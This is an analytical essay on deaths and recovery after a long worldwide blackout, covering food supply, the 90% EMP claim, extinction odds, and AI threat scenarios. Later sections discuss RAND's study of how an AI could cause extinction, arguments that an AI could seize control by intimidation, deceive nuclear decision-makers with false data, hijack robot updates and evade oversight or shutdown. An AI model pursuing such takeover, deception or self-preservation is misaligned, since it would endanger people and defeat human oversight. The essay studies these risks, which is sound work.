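No industrial country has ever gone a year without electricity, so estimates of how many people would die, and whether the survivors could rebuild, come from models and from comparisons with the distant past. The estimates range from there being enough food for everyone to nine in ten people dying, partly because they are based on different assumptions about how well people would share what was left.

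### Why a long outage is worse than a short one

During a short blackout, people rely on stocks such as food at home, water in raised tanks and diesel at hospitals. In a long blackout these stocks run out, and the industries that normally refill them also need electricity.

Suppose Eastvale hospital's generators burn 10,000 litres of diesel a day and a road tanker holds 30,000. The hospital then needs a delivery every three days. The fuel depot needs electricity to fill the tanker, the refinery needs much more to make the diesel, and the driver needs fuel to get to work. A portable generator could power the depot, but hundreds of other depots, hospitals and waterworks would need the same generators and diesel.

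Water and sanitation would fail at about the same time. Treatment works would run out of chlorine, and untreated sewage would flow into rivers that people downstream drink from. People could boil water and dig latrines. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) found that water, sanitation, shelter, health and transport needs could be met for nearly everyone in the short and medium term. If "nearly everyone" means 99% of the world's population, the needs of about 82 million people would still go unmet.

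Machines also wear out. In the first week, a crew can replace a broken pump seal from the storeroom. By the sixth month it might have to take one from another pump, because the factory that makes the seals has no power.

Food would probably become the biggest problem. A city has about three days' supply, according to testimony in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Silos and warehouses hold much more, but modern farms can't refill them without fuel and fertiliser. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how long stocks of both would last if industry stopped everywhere at once. The world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground, measured by energy content, and farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. The diesel could keep tractors running for about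 16 months if farmers got all of it, but generators like Eastvale's and most lorries would need diesel too.

Fertiliser would run out sooner, because the nitrogen fertiliser left over from a normal year is only about 12% of what farmers use. The first harvest after the disaster would therefore be poor, and the second would be worse.

### Restarting the grid

A black start gets harder the longer a grid has been down. The batteries that power a substation's switches and protective equipment typically last for hours, as does the backup power for phone networks. After that, crews can't use a substation until they bring a generator to it, and they may have no way to call the control room. Each failed attempt to restart the grid also uses up fuel and battery charge.

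A restart would still be possible. Engineers could recharge the batteries from small generators and begin with a hydroelectric dam, which doesn't need fuel. They could then supply one town at a time and give priority to the refinery and the waterworks. After a long outage, some regions would probably have power within weeks while others waited much longer, at least if nobody interfered.

Broken equipment could cause a much longer delay, and large transformers are the main worry. They change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and many are built to order. Moersdorf and colleagues put the production time at 12–24 months. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in August 2025 that the average wait for a power transformer had reached 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Part of that wait is time in a queue, which a government could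 reorder in an emergency. But transformer factories also need electricity, and if every country lost transformers at once, all of them would compete for the same new ones.

Recovery time therefore depends heavily on how many transformers an attacker destroys. Suppose a country has 2,000 large transformers and its suppliers can make 200 extra ones a year. Replacing 20 would take about five weeks, and the country may already have enough spares. Replacing 1,000 would take five years. During that time, engineers could ration power through the transformers that still worked, so the country would have some electricity, but it would be very poor.

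An attacker could turn the power off much more easily than destroy the equipment that carries it. Hackers can destroy heavy equipment, as engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 when they wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending malicious commands to its controls, but that was one machine in a planned test. To destroy 1,000 transformers, an attacker would have to defeat the protective equipment at hundreds of sites, and some of that equipment is too old to be on any network.

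### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The most widely repeated estimate of deaths is for an attack using an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) rather than hacking. An EMP is a burst of energy, for example from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. The US Congress set up a commission to study the threat after Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman from Maryland, put a provision for it into a defence bill. Physics Today's *US electricity grid still vulnerable to electromagnetic pulses* quotes the commission's 2004 report, in which the commission warned that one attack might degrade at least 70% of the nation's electrical service "all in one instant".

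The 90% figure comes from a novel. At a hearing on 10 July 2008, Bartlett described an advance copy of *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon explodes high over Nebraska and shuts down the whole country's infrastructure. After a year, 90% of Americans are dead. In the hills of North Carolina the figure is 80%, and New York City has 25,000 people left. Bartlett asked the commission's chairman, the physicist William Graham, if this was realistic.

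Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range." He said nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of a country of 300 million people, most of whom don't produce their own food. But Americans had once lived without such infrastructure, and he thought about 30 million people, or 10%, could survive in a basically rural economy. His answer relied on this comparison with the past and didn't include a model of food, water or disease.

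Other people connected with the commission gave different numbers. Lowell Wood, one of its members, said that it estimated tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more", from a blackout lasting more than a year. In the same answer, quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, he said that most Americans would die. Power Magazine reports that the former CIA director James Woolsey later told a Senate committee that there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with them briefly. The report itself used vaguer language, warning that "many people may ultimately die" for lack of basic necessities. Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked for the commission, later gave the figure as "up to 9 of 10 Americans" in a statement to Congress.

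Graham's comparison is a poor way to estimate how many people could survive. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but its land could have fed more. Americans farmed far less land than they do now and still had grain to export. China had more than 400 million people at the time, with almost no industry.

Critics also doubt that an EMP would do so much damage. Bartlett suggested at the hearing that people would have to walk everywhere unless they had an old car, and Graham said that all the commission's test data supported his description. But according to the commission's 2008 report, only three of the 37 cars it tested stopped running, and their drivers could have restarted them. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis cited these tests in 2013 to argue that campaigners were exaggerating the threat. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities fund,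 concluded that one high-altitude explosion could black out several states but not the whole country, and would damage few large transformers. The institute isn't a neutral judge, because utilities would have to pay for much of the protection, and former members of the commission rejected its findings.

Still, the 90% claim isn't absurd if the power stays off everywhere for a year. A city of eight million with three days' food is in terrible danger if no lorries come. But the claim is only as plausible as its assumptions that hardly anyone restores power, moves grain to the cities or sends help.

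### What a cyberattack would leave intact

People often group EMPs with cyberattacks. Graham listed a widespread, well-coordinated cyberattack alongside EMPs among the few threats that could be catastrophic for society, and Hendrycks and colleagues put EMP devices in the same "subnuclear" class as AI cyberweapons. Extreme solar storms are also comparable, because they can drive damaging currents through long power lines. A solar storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours.

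| | Electromagnetic pulse | Extreme solar storm | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Up to most of a continent per explosion | Possibly worldwide, but some regions suffer much more | Wherever the attacker can get in |
| Computers and small electronics | May burn out, even with no network connection | Mostly survive | Hardware usually survives, but software and data may not |
| Large transformers | Some may fail permanently | Some may fail permanently | At risk only where the attacker can defeat their protection |
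| Later damage | None without another explosion | None once the storm passes | Possible for as long as the attacker has access |
| Warning | Little or none | Hours to days | Possibly none |

Losing power would have almost the same consequences if hacking caused the outage as if something else did. For example, a diabetic's insulin would get warm once the refrigerator stopped, whatever the cause. Outside help would also be lost in either case.

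The amount of hardware damage expected from an EMP mostly doesn't apply to a cyberattack. Graham told the committee that after the blackout of August 2003, engineers restored power within two days because the protective equipment had worked and nothing was damaged. He feared that an EMP would burn out the protective equipment, causing transformers and switches to fail too. Hackers could try to cause the same damage by disabling that equipment, as they tried to near Kyiv in 2016, but they would have to succeed at each site. A wiped control computer is also far easier to repair than a burnt-out one, provided somebody has a clean copy of its software.

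Graham also worried that operators who didn't realise what had happened might try to restart the grid and do more damage than the pulse had. This worry applies at least as much to hacking, because an intruder can make a control screen show false readings.

People who campaigned for protection against EMPs tended to see cyberattacks as the smaller threat, even though hackers can return after every repair. At a later congressional hearing, a U.S. House member said that a cyberattack on the grid in the Northeast would probably "pale in comparison" with an EMP. AI could not yet hack well at the time, but most hacked machines remain physically intact even when the hacker is more skilled.

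### Feeding people without industry

In their 2016 paper *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues studied what people could eat if industry stopped indefinitely. They assumed that no electrical machine would work and that farm yields would fall to preindustrial levels, about 60% below today's global average. They concluded that farmers could still grow 115% of the food that humanity needs.

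This is possible because people eat only part of what farms grow. Livestock eat a lot of grain that people could eat, factories turn some into fuel, and about 35% of food is wasted after the harvest. Cole and colleagues assumed that people would stop feeding edible crops to animals, stop making biofuel and halve the waste. Almost everyone would become nearly vegan, while cattle would pull ploughs and eat the parts of plants that people can't. The world has about 1.4 billion cattle, though hardly any of them have ever pulled a plough. There is one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, whereas a preindustrial farm needed only about one draft animal for every 7.4 hectares.

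The margin is thin, though. If 40% of today's yield provides 115% of the food people need, then 35% provides only 100%. There would be enough food if yields fell by 60%, but not if they fell by 66%. The world's population has also grown by roughly 700 million since 2016, which reduces the 115% to about 105%, assuming the same land and preindustrial yields.

Moersdorf and colleagues are more optimistic about yields. They used maps of today's farming to estimate how the yields of four major crops depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then modelled losing most fertiliser and pesticides and all irrigation that needs powered pumps in the first year, and machinery and all remaining industrial supplies from the second year.

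| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

If every crop did as badly as wheat and maize, Cole and colleagues' arithmetic implies that there would still be about 137% of the food today's population needs. But Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to be larger, because they had no worldwide data on seeds or farmers' skills. Most maize farmers in rich countries buy new hybrid seed every year, and seed saved from those plants may grow badly. The model also compares farms that use tractors with farms that don't, but a farmer who has just lost the use of a tractor is worse off than one who grew up ploughing with oxen.

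Losses would vary widely by region, and yields in parts of central Europe could fall by up to 75%. The next table combines the two studies. Its calorie figures show how much food each continent could grow per person at preindustrial yields. An average person needs roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day.

| Continent | Average yield loss, first year / later (Moersdorf and colleagues) | Kilocalories per person per day (Cole and colleagues) | Months of stored food (Cole and colleagues) |
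|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | About 26% in both | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| Asia | About 32% in both | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Europe | 25% / 44% | 1,300 | 6.9 |
| North America | 30% / 48% | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| Oceania | 30% / 48% | 7,400 | 13.2 |
| South America | 25% / 44% | 3,300 | 5.0 |

North America has some of the largest yield losses but could still grow more than twice the food its people need. This is very hard to reconcile with a claim that 90% of Americans would starve because the land couldn't support them. If they starved, it would be because food couldn't be moved from farming states like Nebraska to cities like New York. African farms would lose the least because many of them already use little fertiliser or machinery, but Africa has the smallest food stocks and already grows too little to feed its people.

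For the world as a whole, then, the problem is moving food to people or people to food. Cole and colleagues calculated that 440 million people (280 million from Europe and 160 million from Africa) could move to where the food is, mostly in North America. They would travel on wind-powered ships that carried grain on the return journey. It's hard to believe this would happen within a few months, without phones, while the receiving countries were short of nearly everything themselves. Cole and colleagues deliberately considered only what is technically possible and left economics and politics for later. They thought that with other sources of food, migration between continents probably wouldn't be necessary.

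Trade could do the same job if governments allowed it. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, fed the yield losses into a model of world food trade and found that most countries would lose 25–50% of their imports. The model assumes that exports shrink by the same percentage as the harvest. For example, a country might harvest 100 million tonnes of grain, use 70 million and export 30 million. If its harvest fell by 40%, in the model it would export 18 million tonnes and keep 42 million. A real government would have only 60 million tonnes to feed people and animals that used 70 million the year before, so it might well ban exports completely. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one ban can set off others, so that people go hungry even though enough food exists.

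Both groups of researchers propose remedies:

- Farmers could plant more beans and peas, which add nitrogen to the soil, and return human waste to the fields after composting it.
- People could burn old wood from landfills and use the ash as a source of potassium.
- Villages could extract nutrients from leaves, or fish from sailing ships.
- Governments could store more food, though this is expensive and would raise prices for people who are already hungry.
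- Countries could agree in advance to keep trading in an emergency.

Most of these take months to set up. Cole and colleagues point out that the instructions have to be in the right places before the internet goes down, because nobody could send them out afterwards. A printed booklet in every farming town would cost very little.

These studies assume more damage to machines than a cyberattack would cause. Many tractors, solar panels and diesel generators would still work, and engineers would probably restore some power before the second harvest. The studies are also too optimistic about how people would respond, since they would be frightened and badly informed, and might not trust any message they received. A death toll in the hundreds of millions seems possible if the power stays off in most countries for many months. It is much harder to see how 90% of people could die, unless something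 also stopped the survivors from farming or moving food.

### What 90% mortality would mean

If 90% of Americans died and nobody else did, about 306 million people would be dead. That would be among the worst disasters in history, but it's less than 4% of humanity. For the whole world, with about 8.2 billion people, the arithmetic is

8.2 billion × 0.9 = 7.38 billion deaths,

which leaves 820 million survivors. That is roughly the population of the world in the middle of the eighteenth century.

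Luisa Rodriguez, who researched civilisational collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, asked whether disasters of different sizes would lead to human extinction within about a generation. The table applies her percentages to today's population.

| Share of people who die | Survivors | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, with infrastructure and climate undamaged | 4.1 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
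| 90%, with major damage to both | 820 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99%, with extensive damage to both | 820,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | Probability still below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | Probability above 50% |

Reducing 820 million people to 8,200 would take five more disasters in a row, each killing 90% of the survivors.

If all the critical systems collapsed, Rodriguez expects that even in her mildest case only tens of millions of people would survive indefinitely after the leftover supplies ran out. That is far fewer than Cole and colleagues think the land could feed. She still considers extinction unlikely, because a species can recover from a very small population. She puts the minimum for long-term survival at 100 to 1,000 people, if there are enough of both sexes.

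Survivors would also have time to learn to feed themselves. Rodriguez expects stored goods to last a much-reduced population one to ten years, and one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. But she also describes fit, well-equipped explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Office workers from Eastvale might do no better, but they could learn from nearby farmers.

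Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If there are n groups, each has a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(extinction) = qⁿ.

Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently has a 99% chance of dying out. The probability that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With only 80 groups of 100,000, the probability is 45%, but it's hard to imagine what would give a group that large a 99% chance of dying out.

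The assumption that the groups' fates are independent matters more than the 99% figure. A drought in Kenya doesn't kill farmers in Peru, but some causes could reach every group, and then having more groups doesn't help, a problem Rodriguez acknowledges. A rogue AI that was still running and wanted everyone dead would be such a cause. However, an AI that only had hacked computers would have great trouble finding and killing subsistence farmers, who wouldn't have any computers to hack.

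Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and for some parts she spent only 5–10 hours on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews. So her exact percentages don't deserve much weight. But a disaster that killed 90% of people would leave 820 million, which is so far above a few thousand that she could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without changing the answer.

### Whether the survivors could rebuild industry

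If humanity survived but never regained industry, it would still be an existential catastrophe. Rodriguez's analysis of extinction explicitly leaves out whether survivors would rebuild industry. A large surviving population wouldn't guarantee this, since the world had hundreds of millions of people for many centuries before anyone built a useful steam engine.

The population would recover fairly easily. A population of 820 million that grew by 1% a year would return to 8.2 billion in about 230 years. A Happier World, a video series that summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, notes that Europe's population took two centuries to recover from the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans. The series concludes that humanity would probably rebuild even if 99% of people died, because tools, buildings and libraries would remain and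 some survivors would be engineers or chemists.

The astronomer Fred Hoyle made the classic argument against recovery in 1964. He called developing a civilisation "a one-shot affair" because it uses up the coal, oil and rich metal ores that survivors of a collapse would need to do it again. MacAskill also worries about coal. Survivors would probably need it at first, because solar panels and wind turbines are hard to make without existing industry, but people are using up the coal that is easiest to reach.

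Hoyle's argument is weaker for metals than for coal. The iron people have mined is still in cars, bridges and buildings, and it's easier to get from them than from ore. If 90% of people died, each survivor would have ten times as much scrap. Burned coal can't be reused, but some large deposits remain close to the surface, and survivors could also use charcoal and water power. With these energy sources, recovery would probably be slower rather than impossible.

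Historical evidence on whether survivors could rebuild is inconclusive. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would do so again if they lost it. The Industrial Revolution began only once, so it may have depended on luck. But countries such as Japan and South Korea later industrialised within a few generations, largely because they could copy others. Survivors would likewise know that electric motors and vaccines are possible, and would have broken motors to take apart.

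The time needed for recovery would depend on how far society had fallen. The essay *How long until recovery after collapse?* divides the path from early societies to a global civilisation into three stages, starting with the change from hunting and gathering to settled farming. Survivors of a long blackout would almost certainly skip that stage and most of the next.

Modern industry might be much harder to restart than the industry of 1900. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses whether a certain kind of complexity could make a society so fragile that the fragility is itself an existential risk. For example, a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers, many of which need chips themselves. Survivors couldn't easily rebuild this network one piece at a time, but they could start with simpler machines, as their ancestors did.

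Recovering from a cyberattack would be easier in some ways than recovering from many other catastrophes, because the attack wouldn't darken the sky, poison the soil or knock down factories. But it could erase a lot of knowledge that exists only on computers, including designs, maintenance records and the safety settings for chemical plants. Textbooks on paper would explain how refineries work in general, but not how to run a particular one. Copies on disconnected drives would help a great deal. After a cyberattack in 2017, Maersk used data from an office in Ghana that happened to be offline to rebuild its network.

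Writers also disagree about what "recovery" means. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that they rarely define it, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which it could cause its own collapse. A recovered civilisation could therefore collapse again. If the chance of rebuilding after each collapse were 90%, the chance of recovering from five in a row would be about 59%, and lower if each civilisation used up more of the easily mined coal.

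Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks humanity is unlikely to go extinct after a collapse or to fail to recover from one, though he doesn't rule out either. In a comment on the video's script summarizing his chapter, he says it is more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Those systems might be much worse for long-term progress than today's. For example, a society could have power stations and airliners again but be a dictatorship that is never overthrown.

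An AI that survived the collapse could make recovery less likely by destroying each new power station. But people could try again anywhere with a river and scrap iron, and they could keep trying for centuries. To stop them permanently, the AI would need to be able to use force almost anywhere in the world.

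## Scenario studies and expert surveys of extinction

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, covers nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). In its scenarios, an AI would use hacking to get control of something deadlier. The report doesn't treat a cyberattack alone as a possible cause of extinction.

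### RAND's three scenarios

Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team tried to disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction if anyone survived.

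The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. RAND concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of them. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

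RAND couldn't rule out extinction through engineered diseases, but killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. In the full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

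Such a plan would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that somebody was probably making CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, because emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. An AI that released 300 million tonnes of gas over 30 years would emit about 770 times that increase each year. It could falsify the factories' records, but it would also have to fool every laboratory that samples the air.

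RAND accepted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A cyberattack could also make other disasters deadlier, for instance by stopping governments from sending warnings or moving food.

The study is only moderate evidence that no route to extinction exists, because three people could easily have missed one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't list all the disasters that advanced AI might cause, and that they tend to expect only the kinds that have happened before. It proposes that some people keep writing detailed scenarios while insurers separately estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one recent exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at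 a particular street corner in Atlanta. A hacking scenario could be just as specific about which countries lose power, for how long, and how many transformers break. That detail might make people either more or less worried, because some fears look less likely once every step is written down.

### What an AI would need besides hacking

RAND concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction. The right-hand column below gives estimates of how much hacking would help with each.

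| Capability in RAND's study | What hacking could contribute |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Nothing, unless an attacker used it to change an AI's goals |
| Control of key physical systems | A lot where computers run the equipment, little where people have to act by hand |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Stolen money and identities, private messages, false instrument readings |
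| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | Control of existing robots and data centres, but no new ones |

Hacking matters most for controlling physical systems. But a password to a chemical plant's computers wouldn't give an AI raw materials, and the staff would notice if the plant started making something else, so the AI would have to deceive or pay them.

An AI would find it even harder to survive without people. In the pathogen scenario, RAND expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". More robots would change this if they were good enough to repair power stations and each other. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An attacker who controlled a robot maker's update channel could gain a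 workforce by sending out a malicious update, which is how NotPetya got into Ukrainian companies.

By RAND's standard, a cyberattack alone would fall far short of extinction. Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand people, and even a very long worldwide loss of power would probably leave hundreds of millions of people or more alive. But this is evidence only about extinction. RAND's team deliberately didn't study whether civilisation could collapse forever or people could permanently lose control.

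### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It questioned why a very capable AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. Its main objection was that people who seize power rarely kill everyone to do it, but kill enough people to show that resistance is hopeless. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argued, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked. One of its members argued in the comments that the AI would have billions of years.

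The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. That is about one death per 7,800 inhabitants. At the same ratio, an AI would have to kill only about a million people to conquer the world.

The example shows that the number of deaths is a poor measure of how hard a conquest is, but it leaves out most of what made the conquest possible. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands, and the Dutch knew whom to surrender to and what would happen if they didn't. An AI with only hacked computers could threaten to keep Eastvale's power off, but it couldn't send soldiers to stop the hospital's staff from disconnecting its computers. The occupation ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI would have to defeat every country before there was nobody left to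 come to the rescue.

The argument about unlimited time depends on how secure the AI's control is. Suppose that in each year after a takeover there is a small probability h that the AI kills everyone, and a small probability r that people regain control for good. If neither changes, the probability that extinction comes first is approximately

h ÷ (h + r).

If h is 0.1% and r is 1%, the probability of extinction is about 9%. If r is only 0.01%, it is about 91%, and if r is zero, extinction is eventually certain. So an AI that had permanent control and kept trying would eventually succeed, but one that held power for only a century might not.

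A commenter objected that the Observatory was changing the question, since RAND had limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The objection is partly fair, because the Observatory's reply doesn't show that nuclear weapons or gases are deadlier than RAND thought. But an AI that took over first and killed everyone later would still have caused extinction, so RAND's team should have considered this route. Taking over first would also make some of the obstacles RAND identified less serious, because an AI in power could have people maintain its data centres until it had enough robots, and could spend decades looking for isolated communities.

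The reply doesn't show that an AI could take power. The Observatory suggests that it might manipulate people through social media, or hack banks and hire people with the money. These are plausible ways to begin, but the Observatory admits that the scenario is speculative and that calculations can't do much to prove or disprove it. Its argument provides little evidence that a takeover is likely. Still, RAND's finding that killing everyone is hard offers little reassurance about a takeover, because permanent control by an AI would already be an existential catastrophe.

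### How hacking could start a nuclear war

Hacking could kill far more people by starting a nuclear war than by causing a blackout. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in Nature Food that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. RAND's conclusion that some people would survive is compatible with this estimate. But farming would be harder for those survivors than for survivors of a cyberattack alone, who would still have normal weather.

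RAND examined three ways that AI might lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable. A government might deliberately give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI might use political propaganda or false technical data to deceive the people who make those decisions. Or it might take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through computer connections and at a future time when safeguards were weak. The Existential Risk Observatory says RAND considered both deception and unauthorised control serious risks.

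False warnings are already common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in early-warning systems, nearly three a week. People had to assess each one before ruling it out. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had run a training program on the live system. Officers checked with radar and satellite stations, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

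This check works because the same accident rarely affects satellites and radars together. If each system wrongly showed an attack once in 1,000 days, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. An intruder who could make both systems show the same fake missiles would remove that protection. This would be much harder than fooling one system, but much more convincing than an ordinary false alarm.

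An attacker might instead interrupt communication between leaders and their weapons. In October 2010, a hardware fault in Wyoming disrupted launch officers' contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. Nobody was threatening the United States that day, so the fault was mainly a maintenance problem. During a confrontation with Russia, officials might have mistaken it for the start of an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that AI could make nuclear submarines and missiles easier to find. A government that fears losing its weapons has more reason to use them early.

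There is less public evidence about whether hackers could get into these systems. In a 2018 study for Chatham House, a British research institute, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis judged that attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems were relatively likely and becoming more so. They warned that such attacks could cause launches based on false information or make leaders stop trusting their own weapons. The same year, the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development. In one test, two people got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. The office didn't name the systems, so these results don't show how secure nuclear weapons are.

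Some nuclear systems have been harder to hack because they are old. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a network that carries nuclear orders. Newer systems will probably be more connected. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes American plans to link nuclear command and communications to a command network in which AI helps to organise and analyse information from all the armed services. If that network were compromised, a commander could receive false information, even if AI had no say in when to launch. A 2018 RAND paper on AI and nuclear war warned that such systems might be open to "adversarial subversion", as ScienceBlog reported. AI could also make these networks more secure, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges.

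A crisis can weaken safeguards even if nobody hacks them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Air Force hurried to prepare its first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom base in Montana. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them, although it had no authority to. American missiles now have coded locks, but RAND's condition that safeguards be weak could suddenly be met, and an AI might cause the crisis that weakens them.

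### Blaming the wrong country

An AI might not need access to any nuclear system to provoke a nuclear war. If it blacked out much of the United States during a dispute over Taiwan, the American government might blame China. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review stated that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its population or infrastructure. Many analysts understood this to include cyberattacks.

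AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts whose discussions help inform official talks. They fear that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible. Investigators usually need much longer. OpenAI took 12 days to suspect its own models of the attack on Hugging Face, and security companies still disagreed weeks later about who had attacked Poland's energy sites.

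The most dangerous combination is a real cyberattack and a false missile warning, because each makes the other more believable and a government that thinks missiles are coming may have less than half an hour to decide how to respond. A blackout alone seems much less likely to cause a nuclear launch. The government could wait for better evidence, and its leaders would know that a mistake could destroy their own country. Governments have so far responded to serious cyberattacks with sanctions, criminal charges and cyberattacks of their own.

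In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement in 2024, affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

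Such promises help with one of RAND's three routes, in which a government gives AI too much of a role in launch decisions. They do little about deception, because a human who sees false signs of incoming missiles can still order a launch. A way to talk during an incident might help more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel. If a rogue AI attacked an American command network, China could use such a channel to deny responsibility and offer evidence. This would work only if Washington believed China and both sides were sure that nobody had hacked the channel.

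Older arms control agreements are getting weaker. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It suggests that agreements covering AI and nuclear weapons together may nevertheless be easier to reach than agreements on either alone.

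An AI that wanted to survive would have good reasons to avoid a nuclear war, which could destroy its data centres and the power stations that supply them. A nuclear war caused by hacking is therefore more likely to involve an accident, a human attacker, or an AI that doesn't care what happens to it. The risk of such a war is also a reason not to judge an AI's hacking only by its direct damage.

### What surveys of experts measure

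People who work on AI often give a probability that it will cause a catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. These figures usually cover every way that AI might go wrong, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the criticism that they are only a "gut feeling". It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would need to become much better at planning for the long term, hiding its actions, evading oversight, accessing real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Hacking skill would help with most of these, but it couldn't replace long-term planning.

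For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

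For each risk in a subject they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Eighty-four claimed expertise in the category that covers cyberattacks and weapons. Participants considered one future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another in which both take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

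| Category | What it covers | Catastrophic harm by 2030, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to hack, to develop weapons or to use them for mass harm | 21.0% (95% interval 15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
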